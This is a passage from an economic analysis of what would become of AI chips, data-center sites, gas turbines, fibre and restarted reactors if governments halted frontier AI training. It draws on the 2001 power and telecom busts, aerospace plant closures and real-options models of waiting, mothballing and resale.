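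If a halt stopped only research, the natural buyers of surplus chips would be companies that run finished models for customers. They would buy used chips as gamers did in 2018 and 2022, with the advantage of already owning suitable buildings. CoreWeave has shown that accelerators can have a second user by renting A100s to new customers after their first contracts ended. But it did so during an AI boom, and during a halt far more chips would come onto the market at once.

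If the halt also covered deployment, the remaining buyers would be much smaller. Universities and national laboratories could use accelerators for weather forecasts, chemistry and physics, and they have some of the necessary buildings. But their budgets are small compared with those of AI companies, and many of their calculations need high-precision arithmetic, for which some recent accelerators, such as Nvidia's B300, have very little hardware. Film studios could use a few for visual effects. Armed forces and intelligence agencies could afford more, but they might want them for the same work that the law forbids elsewhere.

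AI developers in countries outside the halt would probably offer the highest price for the chips. If owners could sell to them, the halt would move unused computing capacity abroad and might speed up frontier training there. A government could prevent this with export controls or by keeping large groups of chips under supervision, as the Machine Intelligence Research Institute proposes, but the chips would then still be available to developers when the halt ended.

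Ethereum's switch was permanent, so its miners gained nothing by waiting for the old rules to return. But an AI company that expected a halt to end in a year or two might keep its accelerators if storing them would lose it less money than selling them immediately.

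## Power plants and fibre networks built for demand that did not arrive

Accelerators lose much of their value within a few years, but the power plants and cables that serve data centers last for decades. If AI developers stop growing, there is more time to find another use for them. Around 2000, American companies built power plants and cables much faster than demand grew. Many owners went bankrupt and their suppliers shrank, but most of the plants and much of the cable stayed in service.

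### The gas-plant boom

From the mid-1990s, many American states opened their electricity markets to competition. Independent companies could build merchant plants, which sell power at the market price and have no guaranteed customers. Most chose natural gas, which was cheap at the time. In a combined-cycle plant, burning gas drives one turbine, and the hot exhaust makes steam to drive another. These plants were efficient and quick to build.

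The growth of data centers helped drive the rush to build power plants, according to the trade publication Utility Dive, and officials warned of blackouts without them. According to Sansom and Schaal's *Why it happened?*, developers planned by 2001 to add 380 gigawatts to a national total of 750. (A large nuclear reactor supplies about one gigawatt.) Electricity demand was growing by 2% or 3% a year, so the plans would have covered about sixteen years of growth.

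Then the dot-com crash and a recession held demand down, and the collapse of the energy trader Enron made lenders wary of the whole sector. Sansom and Schaal found that developers dropped almost a quarter of the planned capacity in the six months after regulators announced an investigation of Enron in October 2001. Industrial Info Resources, a market research company, later counted 238 gigawatts of capacity that developers had cancelled or put on indefinite hold within two years. In Ohio, companies shelved or withdrew 15 of the 30 plants the state had approved since 1998, according to The Vindicator's *Companies back off plans for adding power plants*.

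Developers mostly finished the plants they were already building when the bust began. The country added 77.1 gigawatts in 2002, the peak of the boom, then 50.7, 27.0 and 20.0 in the next three years, according to POWER Magazine's *Stressed merchant industry hopes for better days*. In the four years after Enron's collapse, the industry added about 175 gigawatts, almost a quarter of the capacity it had started with. This was less than half of what developers had planned, although those plans were never realistic.

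### What happened to the owners and the plants

Owners had expected the new combined-cycle plants to run 50% to 70% of the time, but in 2003 the plants ran only about 34%, according to *Recent mix of electric generating capacity additions more diverse* (2011), a report by the US Energy Information Administration. Gas also became much more expensive, rising from about $2.50 per million British thermal units at the start of 2000 to a peak of almost $15.50 in December 2005.

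Mirant, which had plants in 14 states, filed for bankruptcy in July 2003 with $11.4 billion in debt. It was the third large power producer to do so in two months, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Mirant Corp. Files Chapter 11 Papers*. Calpine followed in December 2005 with $22.5 billion in liabilities. It lost almost $10 billion that year and planned to cut nearly a third of its staff, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Calpine Bankruptcy Filing Came as It Amassed $10-Billion ’05 Loss* (2006).

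Most of their plants kept running. American bankruptcy law lets a company keep operating while a court reorganizes its debts. A plant's electricity sales may not cover its construction loan but still exceed the cost of gas and staff, so closing it would add to the loss. Mirant said its three plants in the San Francisco Bay Area would stay open, according to the Alameda Times-Star's *Mirant’s plants to keep operating; Energy company files for bankruptcy*. Calpine had 92 plants when it filed for bankruptcy and still owned 77 when it left in January 2008, according to the credit report *Summary* (Venkataraman, 2008).

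Other plants sold cheaply. Some modern ones went for 50% to 70% of what they had cost, and Duke Energy agreed to sell about 6.1 gigawatts, nearly all of it gas-fired, for around $245 per kilowatt. At those prices, new owners needed far less income to make a profit. Two decades later, the investment company Blackstone paid about $1,600 per kilowatt for a gas plant in Pennsylvania. Inflation explains only a small part of the difference, though Blackstone's plant was also newer. Calpine also became valuable again, and in January 2026 the power company Constellation bought it in a deal worth $26.6 billion including debt, partly to supply data centers, according to POWER Magazine's *Constellation Completes Acquisition of Calpine; Groups Have 55 GW of Generation Capacity*.

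The plants took a long time to become busy. Combined-cycle plants ran 40% of the time in 2008 and 57% in 2022, according to EIA's *Natural gas combined-cycle power plants increased utilization with improved technology* (2023). Those built in the 2000s averaged 55%, which was within the range their builders had expected. Electricity demand hardly grew over that period. The plants became busier mainly because drilling companies learned to extract gas from shale, which made gas cheap enough for gas plants to replace coal plants.

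If an AI halt left a surplus of power plants, they could likewise replace older ones, such as coal plants. They would then be less useful as latent capacity than accelerators. A company can move a chip from inference to training almost immediately, but these power plants would be supplying homes and factories. To get that much electricity again, AI developers would have to outbid those customers or wait for someone to build new plants.

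### The turbine makers after 2001

In December 2001, Jeff Immelt, then chief executive of General Electric (GE), said turbine orders might fall "a little" in 2002, according to Oil & Gas Journal's *GE foresees turbine order slowdown in 2003* (2001). Orders at GE's power division actually fell 42%, from $24.5 billion to $14.2 billion.

GE's *Form 10-K* (2003), its annual report to regulators, shows that the division's revenue nevertheless rose 13% that year and its operating profit rose 29% to $6.3 billion. GE was still delivering turbines that customers had ordered during the boom, and customers who cancelled had to pay termination fees, which added $0.9 billion to profit after related costs. At the height of the boom, manufacturers had also made customers sign reservation agreements and pay non-refundable deposits, according to an industry magazine cited in RICHES's *Footnote to History*.

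The contracts protected GE's profit for about a year but did not keep its factories busy. EEPower reported that GE expected turbine shipments to fall by 80% or more within two years. GE's plant in Greenville, South Carolina, shipped 244 gas turbines in 2002. The company expected it to ship 120 in 2003 and probably about 60 in 2004, according to The Electricity Forum. The power division announced 2,500 job cuts in July 2002 and more the following year.

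GE still earned money from repairs and spare parts for the turbines already in place, and in early 2003 it had 20% more of them under service contracts than a year before. Chinese power companies also agreed to buy 13 systems for $900 million. GE also kept developing new turbines, and in late 2002 it began testing the most efficient gas turbine yet built. However, EIA dates the arrival of advanced turbines in that class to the mid-2010s, more than a decade later.

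Turbine makers then went through another slump. In 2018 GE warned that the world market could be as small as 30 gigawatts that year, about half the annual sales at the height of the boom. It had already announced 12,000 job cuts in its power business, according to Turbomachinery Magazine.

### Fibre that carried no light

In the late 1990s, the telephone company WorldCom claimed that internet traffic was doubling every three months, or growing sixteenfold a year. The researcher Andrew Odlyzko later concluded that traffic had roughly doubled each year, according to Laser Focus World, an optics trade magazine. Deseret News reported in 2001 that companies had spent $35 billion on communications networks in two years and laid 100 million miles of fibre. Only 5% of the fibre in the ground was in use. Fibre carries nothing until its owner lights it by attaching lasers and amplifiers to send signals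 through the glass.

That percentage overstates the mistake. Fibre costs little compared with digging, so carriers put as many as 432 strands in a cable to avoid digging up the same street again. The equipment already attached to the fibre cost much more, so its use is a better measure of overbuilding. At the end of 2002, internet traffic filled only 5% to 15% of that equipment's capacity in North America. Some of the rest was necessary backup, but much of it was there for growth that had not come.

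The price of a ten-year contract for a line that could carry almost 600 telephone calls fell from $12 million in 1999 to $1.8 million two years later. More than 60 telecom companies went bankrupt, and the industry laid little new fibre for most of a decade, according to Communications of the ACM. American internet traffic still grew 85% in 2002. Odlyzko concluded that there had been a severe crash among equipment suppliers but none in telecom services, where total revenue was still rising.

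Accounts differ on whether networks ever used all the spare fibre. ISE Magazine's *The Perils of Irrational Exuberance* claims that they eventually did. An article in Communications of the ACM found that much of it was still dark about a decade after the crash, and that nobody knew exactly how much. The two articles may be describing different dates, but without a count, the claim that networks used all of it is doubtful.

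Spare fibre, like a data center building with a grid connection, can sit unused for years and then be fitted with the latest equipment. But older equipment may no longer be worth running. In 2002, operators switched off TAT-8, the first transatlantic fibre cable, because a single wavelength of light on the newest cables could carry about 18 times as much data as all of TAT-8.

The suppliers suffered more lasting damage. Corning, the largest fibre maker, idled its plants and laid off 12,000 workers, according to the Berkeley Daily Planet (2002). JDS Uniphase, which made network components, reported an annual loss of $56 billion. The Dallas Fed, a regional branch of America's central bank, recorded an 86% fall in an index of communications-equipment shares between March 2000 and September 2001.

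Research also suffered at the equipment maker Lucent, which owned Bell Labs, where the transistor was invented. The Vindicator's *Bell Labs struggles to regain its glory* reports that the lab's staff fell from 30,000 in 1999 to about 10,000 after the crash, and that the number doing long-term research halved to 500. The drop in total staff overstates the damage, because Lucent had transferred many of the employees who left the lab to new companies. The halving of long-term research is stronger evidence, especially since Lucent also cut its research and development spending by 34% in a single year.

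GE and TSMC kept their research going through severe slumps, but both were profitable, while Lucent was losing billions of dollars. During an AI halt, a supplier's research would depend heavily on how much money the company had and what else it could sell. The fibre networks did not protect the companies that had equipped them, because owners with spare capacity had little reason to buy more equipment.

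### Power for AI in 2026

A company that wants to build a large data center first asks the local utility for a connection. Engineers study whether existing lines and substations can carry the extra load, and the utility then builds what is missing. This can take years, which is why developers wanted old cryptocurrency mining sites. Some developers build their own power plants instead. The investment firm Knighthead is developing a 4.5-gigawatt gas plant beside a planned data center campus in Homer City, Pennsylvania, on the site of a former coal plant. It would be the largest gas plant in the country.

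Turbines are scarce as well. GE Vernova, which took over GE's power business, had 116 gigawatts under contract in July 2026 and was taking reservations for delivery in 2031 (Martucci, 2026, *GE Vernova gas turbine backlog climbs to 116 GW*). Siemens Energy had a backlog of 69 gigawatts, and Mitsubishi had a backlog of 35 gigawatts of large turbines (Jaffe, 2026). Siemens Energy's customers were waiting three years or more (Penrod, 2026, *Siemens’ gas turbine backlog nears 70 GW as company expands manufacturing*).

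Not all of these orders are for data centers. Only 53 of GE Vernova's 116 gigawatts were firm orders, according to Turbomachinery Magazine (2026). The other 63 were reservations for places in the production queue, similar to those made in the earlier boom. In a halt, data center developers would probably give up reservations before they cancelled turbines already in production. Other customers would take some of the places they gave up while the queue remained long.

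Eugene Kim, an analyst at the research company Wood Mackenzie, told Utility Dive that the earlier bust had "burned significantly" both turbine makers and utilities, and that utilities had become more cautious. GE Vernova's plans for turbine production are also consistent with caution after the bust. The company already has almost six years of work at its 2026 rate, but it expected to raise annual output by only 50% in about four years, from 20 gigawatts in late 2026 to 24 in 2028 and 30 in 2030.

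Mitsubishi is less cautious and plans to double its manufacturing capacity (Penrod, 2026, *Mitsubishi’s large-frame gas turbine backlog reaches 35 GW*). The shortage has also brought the Italian manufacturer Ansaldo Energia back to the American market (Patel, 2026, *Ansaldo Returns to U.S. Gas Turbine Market*). If AI demand disappeared, a long queue and modest expansion would protect manufacturers from another collapse as severe as the one after 2001. Modest expansion would also slow any construction boom after a halt, because few idle factories would be ready to supply it.

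### Restarting closed reactors

Companies have also decided to reopen nuclear plants to meet AI demand. Unit 1 at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, next to the reactor that had the 1979 accident, closed in 2019 because it was losing money. In September 2024, Constellation announced that it would spend about $1.6 billion to restart the 835-megawatt unit, after Microsoft agreed to buy its power for 20 years. Constellation first planned to restart it in 2028, then moved the date up to 2027. By then the reactor would have been idle for about eight years, and preparing it would have taken about three.

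The Palisades plant in Michigan closed in 2022. Its new owner, Holtec, had bought it to dismantle but then decided to restart it. The federal government offered a loan of up to $1.52 billion, and Michigan contributed $300 million. Inspectors found signs of corrosion in more than a thousand tubes in the steam generators, where heat from the reactor boils water, and Holtec had to repair the tubes. It also had to train and license operators, obtain fuel and persuade regulators to allow the restart of a plant that had officially closed for good. Holtec missed its target of restarting by the end of 2025.

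Three Mile Island's restart budget comes to about $1,900 per kilowatt, and the public loan and grants for Palisades come to about $2,300. New gas plants cost $2,200 to $3,000 per kilowatt, according to the energy analytics firm Enverus. Reopening a closed reactor can therefore cost nearly as much as building a gas plant, though the reactor's fuel is cheaper and reopening it costs much less than building a new one. These plants were latent capacity, but reviving them took years of work and more than a billion dollars each.

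The restarts also depended on a buyer or a government willing to pay. Microsoft's 20-year contract gave Constellation a reason to spend $1.6 billion restarting a reactor that had lost money at market prices. Few customers would offer similar terms during an AI halt, so a reactor still closed when the halt began would probably stay closed.

### If a data center stopped training

Suppose a halt ends frontier training at a data center that can draw 500 megawatts. If its owner moves all the chips to inference, the site uses about as much electricity as before. If there are too few customers for inference, some chips sit idle, the site uses less electricity, and the owner's contract with the utility begins to matter.

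AEP Ohio, a utility that serves much of central Ohio, has one of the best-known rules for large electricity users. In 2025, state regulators approved a plan that makes new data centers pay for at least 85% of the electricity they request, even if they use less. The requirement lasts up to 12 years, including four years for the site to build up to full use. A data center must also show that it can afford this, and it must pay an exit fee if it cancels the project.

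AEP Ohio delivers the electricity, but large customers usually buy the power itself from other companies. The minimum therefore covers the cost of the wires and substations. The table assumes a site that has finished ramping up to 500 megawatts and a delivery charge of $8 per kilowatt per month, a round number chosen for the example.

| Share of requested power in use | Yearly charge without a minimum | Yearly charge with the 85% minimum | Extra cost to the data center |
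|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | $48.0 million | $48.0 million | None |
| 70% | $33.6 million | $40.8 million | $7.2 million |
| 40% | $19.2 million | $40.8 million | $21.6 million |
| 0% | None | $40.8 million | $40.8 million |

Without the minimum, the utility would have to recover most of the last column from its other customers instead of the data center, because the wires cost nearly the same however much electricity flows through them. Even $40.8 million is a small sum for the owner of such a site. Based on the earlier figures for an H100, 500 megawatts could power about 340,000 of these chips, which would rent for nearly $6 billion a year at 2024 prices. The tariff would therefore have little influence on whether the owner kept the chips running once they were installed.

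The rule has more effect on unbuilt sites, because a developer can no longer request power cheaply in several places and decide later which site to use. After regulators approved the rule, the amount of power data centers were requesting from AEP Ohio fell by half. Utility Dive reports that at least 30 states have proposed or approved tariffs for large users. In Virginia, Dominion Energy proposed that large users commit to paying for 14 years. State regulators approved a version that requires them to pay for at least 85% of the line capacity they request and 60% of the generating capacity.

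A minimum payment protects other customers only while the data center's owner can pay. If the owner goes bankrupt, the utility can use any deposit or guarantee and then ask regulators to let it charge its other customers for the rest. Merchant power companies cannot pass the loss on to customers this way, so their shareholders and lenders would bear it, as they did at Mirant and Calpine.

Developers could cancel many power projects before spending much on them. In mid-2025, they planned to open 18.7 gigawatts of combined-cycle plants by 2028 but had started building only 4.3, according to EIA's *Electric generators plan more natural gas-fired capacity after few additions in 2024* (2025). In a pause, they could cancel many of the others, much as developers did in 2001 and 2002. Plants close to completion would probably open anyway.

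Other users could take over some of the power. Kim expects demand for gas generation to grow even without data centers, because coal plants are closing, factories need more electricity and hotter summers increase the use of air conditioning. Dominion's spokesman could recall only one data center project in 20 years that fell through after the company had built infrastructure for it, and another data center was using all of that infrastructure within a year or two. But Dominion serves the area with the most data centers in the world, and the replacement came while the industry was growing. In a halt, many sites would lose demand at the same time, so Dominion's experience is weak evidence that each would quickly find a new user.

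A power plant connected to the grid can sell electricity to anyone the lines reach. A plant built only for one data center may need a new grid connection before it can supply other customers, or its owner may have to remove the turbines and sell them.

### Local votes against data centers

Local opposition limits construction even without a halt. On November 3, 2026, voters in ten states decided 41 local measures to restrict data centers, by CNBC's count. They sided with the industry only in Harwood, North Dakota. Opponents worried about electricity bills, water use and air pollution.

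Two weeks later, Siemens Energy's executives said the elections were unlikely to slow turbine orders from data centers. They also pointed to long-term demand from other industries (Penrod, 2026, *Elevated demand for gas turbines could persist through 2035*). The company has an interest in that view, and Immelt's 2001 forecast shows how wrong a turbine maker can be about its own orders. But turbine makers can still sell to customers in other states or countries, whatever local voters decide.

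A building permit cannot be moved to another site. If AI companies expected a halt to end within a few years, local opposition would give them a strong reason to keep the sites they already had, even if they had to make minimum payments. A company that gave up an approved site might be able to buy chips and turbines again after the halt but be unable to get the town's permission to build.

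## Holding, mothballing or selling idle capacity

A company that keeps an approved site through a halt is paying to be able to build later. Economists call this a real option, which is the right but not the obligation to invest, wait, restart or abandon. Uncertainty about when a halt will end discourages companies from building anything new, but it also gives owners a reason to keep what they already have.

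### Why a company may postpone a profitable investment

Suppose a company can build a data center for $100 million. In a year it will learn whether the government is ending a halt or extending it. The data center will be worth $150 million if the halt ends and $60 million if it continues, and the two outcomes are equally likely. Building now gains the company $5 million on average. If it waits, it will build only if the halt ends, so it gains $50 million half the time and nothing otherwise, for an average of $25 million. Waiting costs it the first year's income, so (ignoring interest) waiting is better unless that income would exceed $20 million.

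Waiting is better here because it avoids the $40 million loss. If the company could always sell an unwanted data center for the full $100 million, building immediately would also gain $25 million on average, and the only effect of waiting would be to lose a year's income. Waiting therefore has value when a company cannot recover everything it spends and expects to learn something important soon.

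In practice, news arrives all the time. McDonald and Siegel (1986), in *The Value of Waiting to Invest*, worked out the best rule for a project whose value keeps changing unpredictably. Let *I* be the cost of the project and *V* its value to a company that starts it today. The volatility *σ* measures how widely *V* swings in a year, *r* is the discount rate, and *δ* is the payout rate, the yearly income a company gives up by waiting, as a share of the project's value. While the company waits, its option is worth *AV*ᵇ, where *A* is a constant and *b* is the larger solution of

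½*σ*²*b*(*b* − 1) + (*r* − *δ*)*b* − *r* = 0

which is

*b* = ½ − (*r* − *δ*)/*σ*² + √{[(*r* − *δ*)/*σ*² − ½]² + 2*r*/*σ*²}

The company should invest when *V* reaches a threshold *V*\*. At that point investing must be exactly as good as waiting, so the option is worth *V*\* − *I*. The two values must also rise at the same rate there, or the company could do better by moving the threshold slightly. Together these conditions give

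*V*\*/*I* = *b*/(*b* − 1)

The table uses a discount rate and a payout rate of 5%.

| Yearly volatility | *b* | Value that justifies spending $100 |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 3.70 | $137 |
| 20% | 2.16 | $186 |
| 30% | 1.67 | $250 |
| 40% | 1.44 | $330 |

At 20% volatility, about that of the American stock market, a company should wait until a project is worth nearly 1.9 times its cost, rather than follow the usual rule of investing whenever it is worth more than it costs. An earlier version of the paper, McDonald and Siegel (1982), used an interest rate of 2% and a volatility of about 14%, which put the threshold at exactly twice the cost. With those numbers, the right to start a project that would only break even today is worth 25 cents for every dollar the project costs.

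The case for waiting is much weaker if the company expects the project's value to fall. In the same calculations, the threshold drops from 2.00 to 1.20 if the expected fall is 5% a year, and to 1.04 if it is 25%. One example is a company whose profits will shrink once rivals have had time to enter its market. AI developers racing one another are in a similar position, so the mere possibility of a halt may do little to slow their chip orders.

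A binding halt would end the race to train the next model, but companies could still compete for scarce sites and grid connections. They would probably reserve these early and postpone buying chips, which they could order later.

Long construction times also favor starting early. The simple model assumes that a project earns money as soon as the company pays for it, but a manufacturer that waits for a halt to end before starting a fab won't have chips to sell from it for about three more years.

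### Waiting for a government to decide

The value of a project under a halt would change less smoothly than the model assumes, because a ban on frontier training would start or end in a single step. *Investment with Uncertain Tax Policy* points out that tax rates also usually stay the same for years and then change in large jumps, and argues that this kind of uncertainty need not delay investment.

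McDonald and Siegel considered one kind of jump, a sudden fall in the project's value to zero, which is roughly what a permanent ban would do to a data center with no other use. A yearly chance of this has the same effect on the threshold as adding that chance to the interest rate. With a 10% chance, the threshold at 20% volatility falls from 1.86 to 1.44. But the same chance also cuts the value of a steady income to a third, so the company is further from building than it would be without that risk.

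*Wait-and-see* (Stokey, 2016) models a firm that knows when the government will change its tax rate but not what the new rate will be. The firm receives a steady supply of projects, such as sites for new plants, that no rival can take. It can store them and save cash, but it cannot undo an investment. Stokey proved that the firm always stops investing for some time before the change. In her worked example, the tax rate is 25% and will change in six months to either 15% or 35%. The firm stops investing at once, and its capital shrinks by about 7% as equipment wears out. When it learns the new rate, it starts many of the stored projects together and makes them larger if the rate is low.

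Economic theory comes close to the overhang argument here, although the model's firm accumulates sites, plans and cash rather than working machines, and turns them into capital instantly. Chip makers could not build fabs that quickly, so after an AI halt orders could jump within weeks, but much of the new capacity would arrive years later.

The expected length of the halt matters too. When Stokey let the decision come at a random date, the firm stored neither projects nor cash if the decision was unlikely to come soon. Companies would likewise have little reason to prepare for the end of a halt they expected to last decades, and would instead adjust to the market as it was.

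The model also assumes that only the firm can invest in its projects. If rivals could take them, firms would compete to invest first and nobody would wait. The assumption holds well for an approved data center site, because only its owner can build there, but poorly for a customer who wants more inference, because any company with spare chips can serve that customer.

A firm end date would remove much of the uncertainty. If companies believed a halt would last exactly three years, a manufacturer that needed three years to build a fab would have reason to start immediately, and cloud companies could order chips to arrive in the final month. Governments that wanted capacity to shrink during a halt would therefore do better to avoid promising an end date.

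Some evidence suggests that companies do wait for political decisions before investing. Candace Jens, a finance professor, found that American firms cut capital investment by up to 15% before elections, according to Freeman Magazine's *Candace Jens*. That drop is much smaller than the complete stop in Stokey's model, but an election threatens most companies' profits much less than a ban on frontier training would threaten an AI developer's.

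### Falls and rebounds after sudden uncertainty

Bloom (2009), in *The Impact of Uncertainty Shocks*, studied what happens when many firms become uncertain at once. He identified 17 jumps in American stock-market volatility between 1962 and 2008, including those after the Cuban missile crisis and the September 11 attacks. Using monthly data and controlling for the level of share prices, he estimated that industrial production fell by about 1% within four months of such a jump and was rebounding by the seventh month.

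Those estimates do not cover investment, which Bloom studied using a computer model of firms that lose money when they resell equipment. When he briefly doubled the uncertainty they faced, the simulated firms sharply reduced hiring and investment for about four months, then caught up on what they had postponed. While uncertainty was high, it discouraged investment as much as a rise in interest rates of about seven percentage points would have.

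Announcing an AI halt would increase uncertainty and remove customers. In Bloom's model, a lasting fall in demand or productivity causes a slump that persists instead of quickly reversing. Chip orders might therefore partly recover a few months after the announcement, once companies understood the rules, but stay well below their old level until the halt ended.

Economists disagree about how much uncertainty contributes to falls in output. Ludvigson, Ma and Ng find that uncertainty about the wider economy often results from falling output, while uncertainty about financial markets is a likely cause. Berger, Dew-Becker and Giglio challenge Bloom's account more directly in *Uncertainty Shocks as Second-Moment News Shocks*. They find that output contracts after large swings in share prices, but that greater uncertainty about the future has no significant effect.

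Baker, Bloom and Terry (2020), in *Using Disasters to Estimate the Impact of Uncertainty*, studied natural disasters, terrorist attacks and political upheavals in many countries. They tried to separate the effect of uncertainty on growth from the effect of growth on uncertainty, and still found that uncertainty reduces growth in the short term. Their method is better suited to the question because recessions don't cause natural disasters. But earthquakes and coups also destroy property and close businesses, so the method works only if the researchers have separated that damage from the effect of uncertainty.

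### Whether to keep an idle chip

The owner of an existing chip has already bought it, and selling or scrapping it is difficult to undo. Avinash Dixit modelled entry and exit decisions together in 1989. In his model, a firm enters a market only when prices are well above its costs, and leaves only when they are well below. Between those two prices it carries on as before, so two otherwise identical firms in the same market may make opposite choices because one already owns a plant. Dixit (1992) observed in *Investment and Hysteresis* that real firms stay in business for long periods while losing money.

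Owners can also mothball an asset, as shipowners do with tankers when freight rates are low. Dixit and Robert Pindyck included this choice in their 1994 textbook, *Investment under Uncertainty*. Mothballing ends the operating losses, but the owner must pay for upkeep and later for the restart. It makes sense only if these costs are low compared with replacing the asset.

A simple formula shows how the choice depends on the length of the halt. Let *p* be the chance per year that the halt ends, *V* what the asset would be worth if it could restart today, *d* the rate at which that value falls, and *m* the yearly cost of upkeep. With a discount rate of *r*, holding the asset until the halt ends is worth

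*pV*/(*p* + *r* + *d*) − *m*/(*p* + *r*)

The first part is the asset's expected value at restart, reduced for the wait and for the value lost during it. The second is the expected cost of upkeep. The average wait is two years if *p* is 0.5 and ten years if *p* is 0.1. The table uses *V* = 100 and *r* = 0.10, and all the inputs are illustrative.

| Asset | *d* | *m* | Worth if *p* = 0.5 | Worth if *p* = 0.25 | Worth if *p* = 0.1 |
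|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accelerator | 0.35 | 5 | 44 | 21 | −7 |
| Power plant | 0.03 | 2 | 76 | 60 | 33 |

An owner should compare these values with what a buyer would pay. If a used chip sells for 28, holding and selling are about equal when *p* is 0.3, an average wait of a little over three years. Holding is better when *p* is 0.5, and selling is better when it is 0.25 or 0.1. The power plant is still worth 33 when the expected wait is ten years. But modern gas plants sold for 50% to 70% of their cost after the boom of 2001, so an owner offered a similar price should sell to someone who would run the plant.

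The −7 for the chip assumes that its owner has promised to hold it until the end. An owner who is free to give up should pay for upkeep only while *p* times the chip's current restart value is more than *m*. When *p* is 0.1, this is true for about two years, until the chip has lost half its value. Storing it for those two years and then scrapping it is worth about 4, so the owner should accept any offer above 4 today.

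A chip that can still serve customers need not be idle. If it earns a net income of 15 in the first year, and this income falls at the same rate as the chip's restart value, the chip is worth 45 when *p* is 0.1 and 68 when *p* is 0.5, much more than a chip in storage. Large numbers of chips are therefore likely to be stored or discarded only if a halt also covers deployment or demand for inference is very weak.

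Storing chips is less attractive when the halt has an announced end date. A chip that must wait exactly three years is worth 13, compared with 31 if the halt could end at any time and the average wait is three years, because the uncertain halt might end early, while the chip is still valuable. A fixed date would give owners more reason to sell old chips and order new ones for when the halt ends.

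Firms may give up research projects sooner than equipment. Weeds (1999), in *'Reverse Hysteresis'*, modelled a firm whose research might not produce a discovery. Unlike in Dixit's result, the firm could abandon the project quickly as its prospects worsened, sometimes while it still expected a profit. A chip designer might therefore keep its existing machines through a halt but soon drop a new design.

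### How quickly accelerators lose value

A rate of 0.35 means a chip loses about 30% of its remaining value each year and retains 35% of its original value after three years. The evidence from 2025 and 2026 is roughly consistent with this, but the experts' estimates vary widely.

Company accounts are one guide to the value of used servers. In 2025 Microsoft, Alphabet and CoreWeave assumed a six-year life when depreciating servers, while the smaller cloud companies Lambda and Nebius assumed five and four years, according to theCUBE Research. After three years, these assumptions leave 50%, 40% and 25% of the original cost on the books as an asset. The 35% in the example is between the last two.

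Managers choose these lives, and their choice affects reported profits. In January 2025 Amazon shortened the life of some servers from six years to five, citing the fast pace of AI development, and expected the change to lower that year's operating income by $0.7 billion (Usvyatsky, 2025, *Amazon revises server lifespan amid AI shift, impacting 2025 earnings*). At about the same time, Meta extended the life of most of its servers to 5.5 years, which added $1.96 billion to its net income in the first nine months of 2025, according to Hudson Labs. Because these two large buyers of similar equipment moved in opposite directions, their accounts are weak evidence of how long it will be useful.

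Michael Burry, an investor known for predicting the American housing crash, thinks chips are really replaced every two or three years. The National Law Review reports his estimate that using that cycle would reduce the large cloud companies' reported earnings by more than $176 billion over several years. Nvidia replied that its customers depreciate the chips over four to six years because they have found them useful for that long. Nvidia has an interest in longer estimates because they make its chips look like a better investment.

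Another investor, Chris Brightman, also argues that chips have a useful life of about three years. According to figures from him reported in Fortune (2026), an H100 earned $36,000 in its second year, a return of 137%. He counts a chip as obsolete once its revenue no longer covers its purchase cost, running costs and the cost of capital. That is the right test for deciding whether to buy a chip, but once the owner has paid for it, the chip is worth running as long as its revenue covers its running costs, which it may do for several more years. Many owners keep older chips profitable to run by moving them from training to less demanding work.

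Chips probably lose more value from the release of newer chips than from breakdowns. Princeton CITP's *Lifespan of AI Chips* argues that heat and electrical stress wear chips out quickly, and that their useful life is about half what company accounts assume. But it notes that Nvidia's GB200 runs models four to five times faster than the H100, which could make a three-year-old chip uneconomic even if it still works.

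Meta reported in 2024 that while it was training Llama 3 on 16,384 H100s, faults in the processors or their memory interrupted the work about 220 times in 54 days. That is equivalent to faults in roughly 9% of the chips a year. Permanent losses were probably lower, since a restart or repair can fix some faults. They would probably be lower still in storage, where chips avoid most of the heat of operation.

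Rental prices measure what customers will pay. In early 2025 an H100 typically rented for $2.50 to $3.50 an hour, and by the third quarter the range was $2.13 to $2.85. A fall of that size every six months would be about 31% a year, close to the rate in the example. One-year contracts fell to a low of about $1.70 an hour in October, then recovered to $2.35 by March 2026 because newer chips were scarce and demand for inference was growing.

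The recovery shows that an old chip can gain value when customers can't get a better one. A long halt could create a similar shortage by slowing new designs and production. If this lowered *d* to 0.15, a stored chip would be worth 58 instead of 44 when *p* is 0.5. Owners might therefore keep old chips longer if a halt also stopped hardware progress, which would partly make up for the chips that manufacturers did not build. In a short halt, new designs would probably keep arriving, and old chips would lose value at closer to the usual rate.

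### What closed aircraft factories sold for

Resale prices from an industry in decline are hard to find, because most studies of used equipment cover ordinary times. *Displaced Capital* (Ramey and Shapiro, 2001) is an exception. It follows the equipment from three large aerospace plants in southern California that closed for lack of customers rather than any fault in their machines. American military spending on aerospace had more than tripled between 1977 and 1988, then fallen back to its 1977 level by 1995. The study records prices and buyers for more than 20,000 lots, which sold for $18.7 million in total.

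Original prices were also available for 127 of the more valuable items from one plant, so the effect of age could be separated from the loss caused by selling. On average, the equipment sold for 28% of the cost of replacing it with equipment of the same age and condition. The loss was greatest for the most specialized machines.

| Equipment | Estimated loss on immediate resale of a new item |
|---|---|
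| Forklifts | 41% |
| Machine tools | 62% |
| Profilers, which shape large pieces of fuselage and wing | 83% |

One plant's wind tunnel went to a company that rented it out for $900 an hour to customers including bicycle helmet designers. The tunnel could produce winds of 270 miles an hour, but most of the new users needed only low speeds and would not pay for higher ones.

Other aerospace companies bought about a quarter of the equipment, though they made less than 1% of all American equipment purchases. They also paid about 40% more than buyers outside aerospace for comparable items. The machines were most valuable to the shrinking industry, even when it needed few of them. Accelerators are probably similar, because fast links between chips are valuable for large AI models and much less so for most other work.

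By contrast, a sample of 391 used aircraft sold between 1978 and 1991, when airlines were expanding, showed no significant loss of value beyond normal aging. Any airline can fly a used plane, much as any AI company can use an H100, so accelerators probably sell more like aircraft during an AI boom. In a halt, most of the usual buyers would have spare chips of their own, and prices could fall much closer to the 28 cents on the dollar that the aerospace plants' equipment brought. Even this might be too optimistic, since an auctioneer told Ramey and Shapiro that aerospace equipment was unusually easy to sell to other industries.

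Low resale prices encourage owners to keep idle equipment. At one of the aerospace plants, the company had once run at very low output for almost ten years without selling its equipment. Ramey and Shapiro suggest this may have been the right decision, because buying the machines again would have cost far more than selling them would have raised. An AI company with plenty of cash might also keep its hardware through a long pause if it expected frontier training to resume.

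### Lenders and governments

An owner in debt may not have that choice. The first aerospace plant's owner had plenty of cash and spent four months looking for buyers before auctioning what was left. Aerospace companies bought 32% of the plant's equipment by value. The second plant's owner was heavily indebted and went straight to auction, and only 4.6% of its sales went to aerospace companies. Ramey and Shapiro attribute the difference mainly to the owners' impatience, since the equipment appeared to be similar.

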